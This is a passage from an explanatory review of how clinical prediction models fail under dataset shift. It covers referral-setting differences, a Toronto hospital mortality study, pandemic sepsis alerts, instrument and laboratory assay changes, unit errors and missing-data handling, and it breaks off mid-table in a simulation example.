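In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) compared referral sources and care settings using data from 23 studies of 35,248 patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The share who had one was 7% among people who came to an emergency department without a referral, 9% in primary care, 20% among patients referred by another doctor, and 24% among hospital inpatients and nursing-home residents.

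PERC, one of the rules tested, uses eight simple items to identify patients who can safely go without further tests. Combined with a low score on another rule, it cleared 21% of the self-referred patients, and 1.1% of those it cleared had a clot. Among referred patients, it cleared only 10%, and 6.0% of those had a clot.

PERC's sensitivity, the share of clots that it caught, was no lower in referred patients (98%) than in self-referred ones (96%). Most of the increase in missed clots among cleared patients comes from the higher prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity stay at their values for self-referred patients, a rise in prevalence from 7% to 20% increases the calculated share of cleared patients who have a clot from 1.4% to 4.6%.

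PERC's specificity (the share of patients without a clot whom it cleared) also fell, from 22% to 12%. The change therefore goes beyond label shift, and adjusting for the new prevalence is not enough. Doctors refer patients who look as if they have a clot, including many who turn out not to, so referred patients without a clot resemble those with one more closely. Among those without a clot, the examining doctor had thought a clot was the most likely explanation in 21% of self-referred patients and 46% of referred patients. Their median level of D-dimer, a fragment of dissolving clots, was 328 if self-referred and 606 if referred.

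The patients in each setting came from different studies, so differences in the studies' methods may explain some of the contrast. The researchers' further analyses suggested that the findings were robust to the choice of studies for each rule.

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between generalizing a model and transporting it. If a model is built in Manchester hospitals, using it in hospitals across the UK means generalizing to a wider population that includes the original one, while using it in family doctors' surgeries means transporting it to a separate population. Neither move has to involve extrapolation. A family doctor's patient can have the same recorded values as a hospital patient but a different risk, as in the sleep-clinic research.

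### The Toronto study

Subasri and colleagues examined age, sex, admission source and hospital type in one dataset. It covered 143,049 patients, with a mean age of 67.8, who spent at least 24 hours on the general medical wards of five academic and two community hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. It used daily averages of 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data, over up to six days. The researchers trained it on data up to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

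To detect a shift, the researchers trained a version of the model on a source group, such as patients at academic hospitals. They then used MMD to compare its predictions for held-out source patients with its predictions for a target group, such as patients at community hospitals. This method had outperformed several alternatives in trials where the researchers created artificial shifts by adding noise to the data or swapping inputs. To monitor for shifts over time, they ran the comparison on a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

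Among patients under 65, the test detected larger shifts at younger ages. It found no significant difference by sex, but it did find shifts for patients from nursing homes and acute care institutions. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data found no shift, but the 14-day window detected shifts in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown.

The age and sex results need careful reading because they compare groups of patients rather than changes over time, and because they come from a test on predicted risks. Young adults on medical wards die less often than old ones, so a perfectly accurate model would give them lower risks and the test would detect a shift. Men and women could have quite different laboratory values and still show no shift if the model gave both groups a similar spread of risks.

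### From academic to community hospitals, but not back

Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detected shift, but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. The first author, Vallijah Subasri, describes the same pattern in a York University press release.

Swapping two samples leaves MMD unchanged, but the test can still be asymmetric because it compares predictions, and each direction uses a model trained on a different source. The academic model gave the two groups of patients a similar spread of risks, while the community model did not.

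The next table gives the changes in performance the paper reports. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate.

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community to academic | Aged 65 or over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Community to academic | Younger | +0.07 | −0.26 |
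| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests | Respiratory disease | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Fewer BNP tests | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Fewer BNP tests | Nervous system disease | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Circulatory disease | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Digestive disease | −0.16 | −0.21 |

For younger patients, the model's ranking was better by one measure but much worse by the other, the AUPRC. A lower death rate among younger patients at the academic hospitals could explain the difference, because it would reduce the AUPRC even if the model ranked patients just as well. The paper doesn't report the death rates needed to check this.

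The losses in the lower rows are large but also the least certain. Subasri and colleagues calculated their margins of error by training each model five times from different random starting points, so the margins reflect variation in training but not chance variation between patients. The change in testing happened at one hospital, and some of its diagnostic groups were probably small.

### The laboratory changes

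At one of the seven hospitals, doctors began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. In a different year, they began ordering fewer D-dimer tests. Both changes left more measurements missing, and both were detected as shifts.

The paper is inconsistent about the years. One sentence dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018. A few lines later, the monitoring period is March 2015 to July 2016 for the D-dimer decrease and September 2017 to January 2019 for BNP. The tests must be swapped in one of the two passages. Anyone connecting these shifts with events at the hospital, or with the losses in the table, should first check the years with the researchers.

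Two of the hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015, but this produced no detected shift. Some press accounts say that it did, which is an easy mistake because the paper's summary and the university's release both refer to shifts in "critical laboratory assays" without naming them. The result shows only that the spread of predicted risks stayed much the same. The new test could still have harmed the model.

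### What retraining recovered

Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community data raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.04, so the two approaches are hard to tell apart. Fine-tuning a model on increasing amounts of community data steadily reduced its performance at academic hospitals.

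Fine-tuning a model from the same type of hospital helped everywhere except at one academic hospital, where the model did best when the researchers left another academic hospital out of the training data. The two hospitals were evidently too different to be grouped together as "academic". They differed most in the share of patients in a diagnostic category made up mainly of people in palliative care. The model performed worst for these patients (an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.86 for circulatory disease).

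Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model during the pandemic. Updating when the detector found a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test on 1,000 admissions and retraining on the previous 60 days of data. With longer training, the model lost patterns it had learned earlier.

The paper reports the resulting gain in AUROC over the unchanged model as 0.44, which can't be right. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been at most 0.56, yet it was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups in the 2019–2020 test data. The figure may be a misprint for 0.044 or may be in percentage points, so the size of the gain is unknown, although it is credible that there was one.

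### New patients or new proportions?

The asymmetry between the hospital types looks like extrapolation. Perhaps the academic hospitals had every kind of patient that the community hospitals had, plus others. Subasri and colleagues' patient counts allow a partial check. The academic hospitals had 2.35 times as many admissions overall, so any group with an academic-to-community ratio above 2.35 made up a larger share of the academic hospitals' patients.

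| Group | Academic admissions per community admission | Share at academic hospitals relative to community hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.35 | 1.0 |
| Aged 18–29 | 3.01 | 1.3 |
| Aged 65 or over | 2.11 | 0.9 |
| From nursing homes | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| From acute care institutions | 2.91 | 1.2 |
| Tumours | 3.87 | 1.6 |
| Infectious diseases | 5.74 | 2.4 |

Every group in the table appears at both types of hospital, so at this level of detail the shift is a change in proportions, and a mild one for some groups. The researchers suggest that the larger share of nursing-home residents at community hospitals may help explain the hospital-type shift. But academic hospitals admitted a larger number of these residents, so a model trained there had plenty of examples. If nursing-home residents made up 10% of academic admissions, they would make up about 18% of community admissions. Reweighting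 one hospital type to match the other on that difference alone would leave an effective sample size of 94% of the original in one direction and 96% in the other.

Broad groups can hide patients unlike any in the training data. "Tumours" includes common cancers that any hospital treats and rare ones that a community hospital might send elsewhere. A community model could have thousands of cancer patients in its training data and none with a particular combination of diagnosis, treatment and blood results. Neither the group counts nor a test on predicted risks can rule this out. Counting the academic patients who are far from every community patient, and the community patients who are far from every academic patient, would test for this directly.

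The asymmetry may also arise simply because the academic model was trained on data from five hospitals and the community model on data from two. Having more patients isn't always an advantage. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* moved models between US hospitals and found a median AUROC loss of 0.018 across all pairs of hospitals, but 0.087 for the model from the hospital with the most patients. The variety of hospitals may have helped the Toronto academic model more than the number of patients did. A study that moves models in only one direction can't measure such an asymmetry. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved a logistic regression model from eICU, a database of many US hospitals, to the Boston data, where its AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The outcome was also more than three times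 as common in the Boston data, and without the reverse test we can't tell how much of the loss came from the direction of the move.

The Toronto results for age and admission source support a similar conclusion. In these comparisons, the source data could also include patients from the target group, so a detected shift for 18- to 29-year-olds doesn't mean that the model was trained without anyone of that age. The Oxford figures suggest that it probably had few deaths in that age group to learn from, which makes this the most likely case of sparse training data.

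The clearest cases of extrapolation are the patients whom the study left out. The Toronto data contain no patients who were under 18, went home within 24 hours or came from outside general medicine. A check on age would flag a 12-year-old, but a 60-year-old surgical patient would pass it and could have ordinary values for all the laboratory tests. The hospital would have to check the ward or the route of admission to recognize that patient as outside the study population.

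## Vital signs and laboratory values

Vital signs and laboratory results come from instruments, so their distribution can change even when the patients do not. *Temporal Artery versus Bladder Thermometry during Adult Medical-Surgical Intensive Care Monitoring* compared forehead and bladder thermometers in 14 intensive-care patients, with 736 readings from each. Temperatures were 38.3 °C or higher in 7% of forehead readings and 23% of bladder readings. A hospital that switched from forehead to bladder thermometers could therefore record about three times as many fevers with no increase in infections.

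### Three causes that can look alike

A rise in recorded fevers can mean that patients are sicker or that the thermometer has changed. It can also accompany a new disease or treatment that changes the risk associated with a fever. A histogram of temperatures can't distinguish these causes, but data on other variables and the outcomes often can.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
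| Sicker patients | Related variables move together, and extreme values often increase most | Covariate shift if the risk for given inputs stays the same; extrapolation if values or combinations leave the support |
| New instrument, assay or unit | One variable moves alone, often from a known date or at one site | The model misreads the input, usually within its training range |
| Same value, new meaning | Inputs may not move, but outcomes change among patients with the same inputs | Concept shift |

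An assay is a laboratory's method for measuring a substance. Misreading is technically a form of concept shift, because the risk for a given recorded value changes, but it helps to treat it separately because the remedy is different. If the hospital can convert new readings to the old scale, it can keep the model.

Heart rate can help to distinguish a real rise in temperature from one caused by new thermometers. Suppose a hospital's records show that heart rate averages 80 beats a minute at 37 °C and rises by 10 beats per degree, with a standard deviation of 12 around that line. In a real outbreak of fever, heart rates should rise with temperatures and stay near the line. If new thermometers read 0.5 °C too high, heart rates will average 5 beats lower than expected from the recorded temperatures. The English hospital has about 62 usable admissions a day, so chance moves its daily average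 about 1.5 beats from the line, and a gap of 5 would stand out on the first day. A drug that slows the heart could produce the same gap, so staff would still have to check the thermometers.

Changes in how an input relates to the outcome are harder to detect because they can occur without changing the values of any input. When *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* weakened the link between one input and the outcome in non-clinical data, KS tests on the two variables involved were non-significant throughout.

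The definition of the outcome can change too. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that when US Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Concept shift would have affected a model trained on the old codes even if no patient's vital signs had changed.

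A statistically significant change in vital signs is little evidence of its cause. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compared average heart and breathing rates in the Boston database between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022. Both differed significantly, with a t statistic of 5.45 for heart rate. If each period had 10,000 stays and heart rates had a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute, the difference would be only about one beat a minute. The paper presents the result as evidence of concept drift, which is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but it compared only inputs.

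### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The study used an alert threshold of 6, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

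| Start of week, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied among the smaller ones.

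There are two published explanations for the extra alerts. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, they were spurious because the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient in April 2020 was more likely than before to have a virus. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker population on the wards. If that explains the increase, many of the extra alerts could have been correct. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both papers.

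The table shows that the cancelled surgery alone can explain a rise in the alert rate from 9% to 14% at most. Even if none of the patients who disappeared from the wards would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among patients of the kind already there. The timing fits this, since most of the fall in patient numbers came before the largest jump in alerts, when daily alerts rose by 321 in a week while the number of patients fell by only 227.

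Newly admitted COVID-19 patients are the obvious source of the alerts, but the alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the letter attributing the alerts to dataset shift gives no accuracy figures. To distinguish between the explanations, a hospital could compare the share of patients with sepsis at the same score before and during the pandemic. If the share stayed the same, the patients were sicker, but if it fell, the same score indicated a lower risk of sepsis than before.

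The answer also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under one widely used definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers often identify suspected infection from a culture order and repeated doses of antibiotics. Some COVID-19 patients would meet that definition without having a bacterial infection. An alert for such a patient is correct by the definition, but Wong and colleagues note that it may trigger a routine designed for bacterial sepsis.

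A new disease does not necessarily make a model extrapolate. Epic released this model in 2018, so its training data had no COVID-19 patients. But fever, fast breathing and low oxygen levels also occur in influenza and pneumonia, so the inputs from COVID-19 patients could still have resembled the training data.

More than 100 organizations still used the original model in August 2025, and 95 used the second version, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the original model's alerts were correct, so false alarms were common even without a pandemic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated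 Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the original, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

### A new test kit at Clalit Health Services

Staff at Clalit Health Services in Israel found a change in a laboratory test by monitoring a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which predicts whether a patient with chronic illness will go into hospital within a year. Nurses use its predictions to decide whom to follow up first. The model has 48 inputs, and Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019.

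In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release. Investigators traced the shift to Clalit's central switch to a new LDH kit in March 2023. The distribution of LDH results then moved further from its old shape over 18 months.

The drift is probably slow because the model uses each patient's most recent LDH result, which comes from the old kit until the patient is tested again. Suppose the new kit shifts results by 0.5 standard deviations and 10% of patients are tested in the first month. The average of all patients' most recent results then moves by 0.05 standard deviations, while the average of that month's new results moves by 0.5. A hospital would therefore find a kit change sooner if it charted new results by test date as well as the model's input.

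To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%.

This effect is small, but it could change which patients near a cut-off get a nurse's visit. Noori and colleagues note that the same drift in a more important input could have mattered more. Their simulation compares two sets of predictions with each other rather than with outcomes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost. It is still a clear example of misreading, because the patients hadn't changed and a conversion between the kits could restore the old meaning of the values.

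### Thermometers, oximeters and breathing rates

Whether a new device reads higher or lower depends on which device it replaces. The forehead thermometer in the intensive-care study read 0.5 °C lower on average than the bladder thermometer. Ravi, Vithyananthan and Saidu (2022), in *Are all thermometers equal?*, tested three types of infrared thermometer on 200 Nigerian outpatients. Forehead-artery and ear thermometers read higher than an oral thermometer, while a contactless one read lower. The record needs to state the type of thermometer, because readings from different types aren't on the same scale.

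Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. *Clinical impact of the oximeters’ inaccuracy (bias and errors)* (Delobel, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) reports systematic errors between −3% and +1% for four common devices. For a patient whose true saturation is 95%, the average reading would be 92% on the lowest-reading device and 96% on the highest. In the NEWS bands listed in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, a reading of 92% adds two points to the score and 96% adds none.

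A fixed correction may not work, because the error can depend on how ill the patient is. *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors* tested devices when little blood was reaching the sensor. Across all low-flow readings, the Masimo device read 1.62 points too high on average and the Nellcor device 0.35 points too low. At the lowest flow, the errors were +3.09 and −3.65 respectively, although these come from at most 21 readings per device. Poor circulation is common in the sickest patients, so a change of device could distort their readings most.

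The meaning of a reading can also change when the patient population changes. Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) covers a study in which oximeters were especially poor at detecting low oxygen in patients with dark skin. *The high price of equity in pulse oximetry* links this undetected low oxygen to higher mortality. If a hospital begins to serve more patients with dark skin, patients with reassuring readings will more often have low oxygen. For a model with no information about skin pigmentation, this is concept shift, and it might barely change the histogram of readings. Replacing the oximeters would help patients but would also change the model's input, perhaps one ward at a time.

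Breathing rate has a different problem, because nurses often measure it by eye. Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, compared nurses' readings with those of a wearable patch in 31 patients in Nottingham. Over 1,121 pairs of readings, the patch read 2.5 breaths a minute higher on average. The nurses recorded exactly 20 in 22.7% of their readings and 21 in only 3.4%. Some nurses may have estimated the rate, or counted for 15 seconds and multiplied by four. Going from 20 to 21 also adds two points to NEWS2 and may oblige the nurse to call for help.

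The patch readings followed a smooth curve with no such spike. If a hospital's spike at 20 disappears the week it introduces patches, the measurement method has changed, because no illness would have that effect. The size of the spike may also differ between hospitals that measure by hand. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* found that preferred values vary by hospital, specialty and patient group.

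Subtracting 2.5 from every patch reading would remove the average difference between the two methods, but individual readings would still disagree. The limits of agreement in Gonem and colleagues' study run from −7.9 to 12.9, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 breaths per minute around the average difference. When the rate changed by more than a trivial amount, the methods agreed on the direction of the change only 56% of the time.

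A nurse's reading may also contain information that a patch can't supply. Gonem and colleagues cite one study in which automated rates predicted death and manual rates did not, and another in which manual rates were better at predicting admission to intensive care. The researchers in the second study suggested that nurses may adjust the number when a patient worries them. If so, a model trained on manual rates has partly learned from the nurses' concern and may need retraining after the switch to patches.

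### Laboratory methods and units

Li and Plebani (2026) explain in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a laboratory value depends on the method, calibration, reagent batch and analyser. Two results with the same name and unit may therefore not be comparable. They recommend recording these details with the model's data and reassessing the model's performance whenever someone changes how an input reaches it.

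Finlayson and colleagues note that older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while high-sensitivity tests can be positive in many conditions. If a model uses "troponin detected" as a yes-or-no input, the newer test will give it more positive results, and each will be weaker evidence of a heart attack. The Toronto monitor detected no shift after the upgrade to the high-sensitivity test.

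Laboratories track moving averages of patients' results to catch faulty analysers between scheduled checks. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* warns that a change in the patient population can disrupt these methods. A laboratory looking for analyser faults wants to ignore such changes, but a hospital checking for extrapolation needs to detect them. Both can use control samples, which have known values that don't depend on the patients. If results for the controls stay the same while those for patients rise, the patients have probably changed. When a laboratory changes equipment, it can test the same blood samples on the old and new equipment.

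Unit errors are recognizable because they multiply every value by a constant. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the factor between mmol/L and mg/dL as 18 for glucose and 11.312 for creatinine. If a program sends glucose to the model in the wrong unit, the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile all change 18-fold. Sicker patients would be more likely to raise mainly the 90th percentile. If only one laboratory uses the wrong unit, the histogram has two peaks.

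A range check easily catches the glucose error, because a normal 100 mg/dL is 5.6 in mmol/L, which looks impossible when read as mg/dL. Urea errors are harder to catch because the normal ranges, 2–7 in mmol/L and 6–20 in mg/dL, overlap. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability* describes a British database of COVID-19 patients that contained urea values in a mixture of units, and the researchers cleaning it could not tell which hospitals used which. A healthy patient's 18 mg/dL, read as mmol/L, would be more than twice the upper limit and could suggest failing kidneys. A normal creatinine in the same patient would be a reason to doubt the urea value.

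Units are missing or inconsistent in up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems, according to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*. In *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, researchers inferred unknown units from the distribution of the values. That is reasonable for assembling a research database but risky as an automatic step before monitoring, because a program that always picks the unit that makes new values look most like old ones could hide a real shift.

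### Impossible values

Some recorded values are impossible in a living patient, such as an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) below zero. The record system partly determines whether these values reach the model. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, some software rejects a body temperature above 45 °C, while other software accepts any number. Changing the record system can therefore introduce or remove impossible values even when care stays the same.

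*Predicting Flow Rate Escalation for Pediatric Patients on High Flow Nasal Cannula* excluded heart rates outside 5–300, breathing rates outside 5–120, and oxygen saturations outside 60–100%, and applied similar limits to other measurements. These limits removed 7,128 of 424,343 recordings, or 1.7%. A hospital could chart this percentage, because a sudden rise would suggest a fault in a device or program. Staff should also be able to see the removed values, because some may come from real emergencies. A critically ill child, for example, can have an oxygen saturation below 60%.

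Fixed limits are also laborious to maintain. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* argues that they become impractical as the number of tests, units and institutions grows. Fixed limits also miss errors that look plausible. *Continuous Temperature Monitoring via Wearable Devices for Fever or Infection Management* lists poor skin contact and sensor drift among the causes of bad data, and a loose sensor can report a temperature that a patient could have.

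The measuring range of an assay can create a different kind of extreme value. A laboratory may report any D-dimer above its limit as ">7650". A program that accepts only numbers would turn this into a missing value and lose the information that the result was very high. If the program stores it as 7,650, the training data will contain nothing higher. If the laboratory later buys an assay that measures up to 20,000, the model would have to extrapolate for patients no different from those it was trained on.

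### Ordinary values in a new combination

A combination of vital signs can be new to a model even when each value is common. Many patients have an oxygen saturation of 88%, and many breathe 14 times a minute, but few have both, because low oxygen usually makes people breathe faster. When a patient does appear to have both, the sensor may have slipped, in which case the model's input is wrong. If the combination is real, perhaps because an opioid has weakened the drive to breathe, the model may be extrapolating.

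Suppose that 8% of 10,000 training patients had an oxygen saturation of 91% or less, and 70% breathed 12 to 20 times a minute. If the two were unrelated, about 560 patients would have had both, but suppose only 20 did. Suppose also that 36 patients with this combination replace 36 ordinary ones among a month's 1,900 admissions.

| Measure | Usual month | This month | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation of 91% or less | 8.0% | 9.7% | 0.004 |
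| Breathing rate of 12–20 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 0.0002 |
| Patients with both | about 4 | about 40 | – |

Both PSIs are well below the usual threshold of 0.1, even though the number of patients with the unusual combination has risen tenfold. So small PSI values for vital signs, like those in an Australian study of emergency triage, don't rule out new combinations.

The model's form determines its predictions for these patients. NEWS scores each sign separately, giving three points for the low saturation and none for the breathing rate. A logistic model without interaction terms also adds separate contributions. Both assume that the two signs add up in the same way at every combination of values, and 20 training patients are too few to test this well.

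Relationships between variables can also expose recording errors. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* plotted heart-failure patients' weights against their heights and found some whose weight in kilograms exceeded their height in centimetres. Staff had probably entered some pairs in the wrong fields. For example, a patient 165 cm tall who weighs 110 kg has a body mass index of 40, but swapping the two numbers raises it to 136. Indexes below 10 or above 70 revealed 196 probable errors, about 0.13% of visit records.

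Checking every pair of inputs isn't practical, since 91 inputs form 4,095 pairs. A hospital can instead check a few pairs that are related by physiology or arithmetic, such as temperature and heart rate, saturation and breathing rate, urea and creatinine, or height and weight. The earlier line for heart rate and temperature also works for individual patients. At 39.5 °C it predicts a heart rate of 105, so a patient with a rate of 66 is more than three standard deviations below the prediction, although neither the temperature nor the heart rate is unusual by itself.

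## Missing values and how often patients are measured

Checks on values don't work when the value is missing, as it often is in hospital records. In the Boston intensive-care data that Nestor and colleagues used, more than 90% of the hourly fields for vital signs and laboratory tests were empty. Most tests are done a few times a day at most, and only for patients who seem to need them. These gaps are inputs too, because a model has to handle them somehow, and their pattern can change even if the patients don't.

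### Why a missing test carries information

Lactate is a blood test for poor circulation, and a high result is a strong sign that a patient may die. Intensive care units record age and vital signs for almost everyone, but according to *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), doctors measure lactate when they suspect circulatory failure or sepsis. A missing lactate therefore often means that a doctor looked at the patient and wasn't worried. The doctor may have relied on information that isn't among the model's inputs, such as the colour of the patient's skin.

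A missing laboratory test can indicate either a lower or a higher risk of death, depending on the test. The largest demonstration is *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which used records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen in one year at two Boston hospitals to predict who would still be alive about three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. With 211 of these tests, the tested patients were more likely to die. They were more likely to live with the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

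The time of a test also helped predict survival. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely test patients at 4 am unless the patients are ill. Agniel and colleagues found that a test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either was predictive.

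These comparisons used one test at a time and mixed outpatients with inpatients. The hour of a blood test partly reflects whether the patient is in hospital, and clinical setting explained some of its effect, but not all. A model used only on inpatients would probably gain less from knowing the hour. But the basic pattern also appears in newer data. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), which covers 297,861 Americans, albumin was missing for 32.1% of those who later lost physical function and 51.4% of those who didn't.

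### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians divide missing data into three kinds, according to what the chance of a gap depends on.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory drops a tray of samples.
- **Missing at random:** it depends only on recorded information. If a hospital's rule is to measure lactate whenever systolic pressure is below 100, then among patients with the same recorded pressure, a gap carries no further information about lactate.
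- **Missing not at random:** it depends on something that isn't recorded, which can be the missing value itself. A doctor orders lactate because the patient's hands are cold.

The data alone usually can't show whether values are missing at random or missing not at random, because the difference depends on the missing values themselves. This matters less for prediction than for estimating the effect of a treatment. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes between two probabilities that a model could estimate. The first, P(Y | X_obs), is the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded inputs X_obs, and it ignores which inputs are missing. The second, P(Y | X_obs, M), also takes into account the pattern of missing values, M. With enough data, a model that estimates the second can be accurate even when values are missing not at random.

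Their example is a model that predicts brain injury, with anticoagulant use as one of its inputs. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say whether they take anticoagulants. Suppose that 10% of trauma patients have a brain injury, and that 60% of those and 10% of the others can't answer. The risk of brain injury is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40% for patients who can't answer, and about 5% for the rest, before taking their answers into account.

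Now suppose the hospital starts taking medication lists from pharmacies, and a list is missing only when the link fails at random. The risk for a patient with a missing list falls to 10%, but a model that uses whether the list is missing still raises its risk estimate as much as before. A model that ignored missing lists wouldn't make this mistake, but it would have lacked useful information before the change.

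### What the model receives instead

A program can fill an empty field in several ways. For example, if a patient has no lactate result today but had one of 1.8 yesterday, the program could enter 1.8 again, or it could enter 2.5, the average among measured patients in the training data.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 2.5 |
| Last value carried forward | 1.8 |
| Regression imputation | An estimate from the patient's other inputs, perhaps 1.4 |
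| Special code | −1 |
| Mean imputation with an indicator | 2.5, and a second input equal to 1 because the value is missing |

Mean imputation gives a patient whose lactate was not measured a fairly high value, because the average comes from patients whom doctors were worried about. For yes-or-no inputs, missing values are usually replaced with the most common answer, so a patient whose history nobody took is entered as not having diabetes. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* that this is sometimes called the "risk factor absent" approach.

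A special code for missing values mixes two kinds of information in one column. If a program stores unmeasured lactate as −1, that −1 records the doctor's decision not to order the test, as *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) points out. The lactate column could then predict death well even if the measured results added nothing. A monitor of that column would also register a change in how often doctors order the test as a change in lactate.

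An indicator keeps the two apart. With R = 1 for a missing value and 0 otherwise, the model is

log-odds = a + b × lactate + c × R.

The fill-in value hardly matters here, because training adjusts c to match it. If b is 0.3, filling with 0 instead of 2.5 raises c by 0.75 and leaves every prediction the same. But the fill-in value has to stay fixed after training. If a program recalculates the average each month, the fill-in value changes while c stays the same, which shifts the predictions for patients with missing measurements.

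Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, reviewed 36 papers on using patterns of missing values and measurement frequency in prediction. The most common approach was to use missing-value indicators and summaries, such as a count of tests. Sisk and colleagues recommend considering these, but warn that they may not carry over to places with different measurement protocols.

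### Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, shows how badly an indicator can fail when the reasons for measuring change. He simulated 20,000 people with two characteristics, P and U, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can use P when someone has measured it. It never receives U, which could be a doctor's impression of the patient. The true risk is

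log-odds of the outcome = −5 + 3P + 5U,

so about 34% of people have the outcome. The chance that P is missing is

log-odds of a missing value = 3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU.

Someone with P and U both at 0.2 has an 88% chance of a missing value for P, compared with 6% for someone with both at 0.8. About half of the people lack a value for P, and they are mostly people at lower risk. About 20% of those without a value have the outcome, compared with nearly 50% of those with one.

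Groenwold fitted a logistic model with mean imputation and a missing-value indicator, then applied it to 20,000 new people from the same population, changing only the rule for who gets measured.

| Who lacks P when the model is in use | AUROC | Average predicted risk minus true risk |
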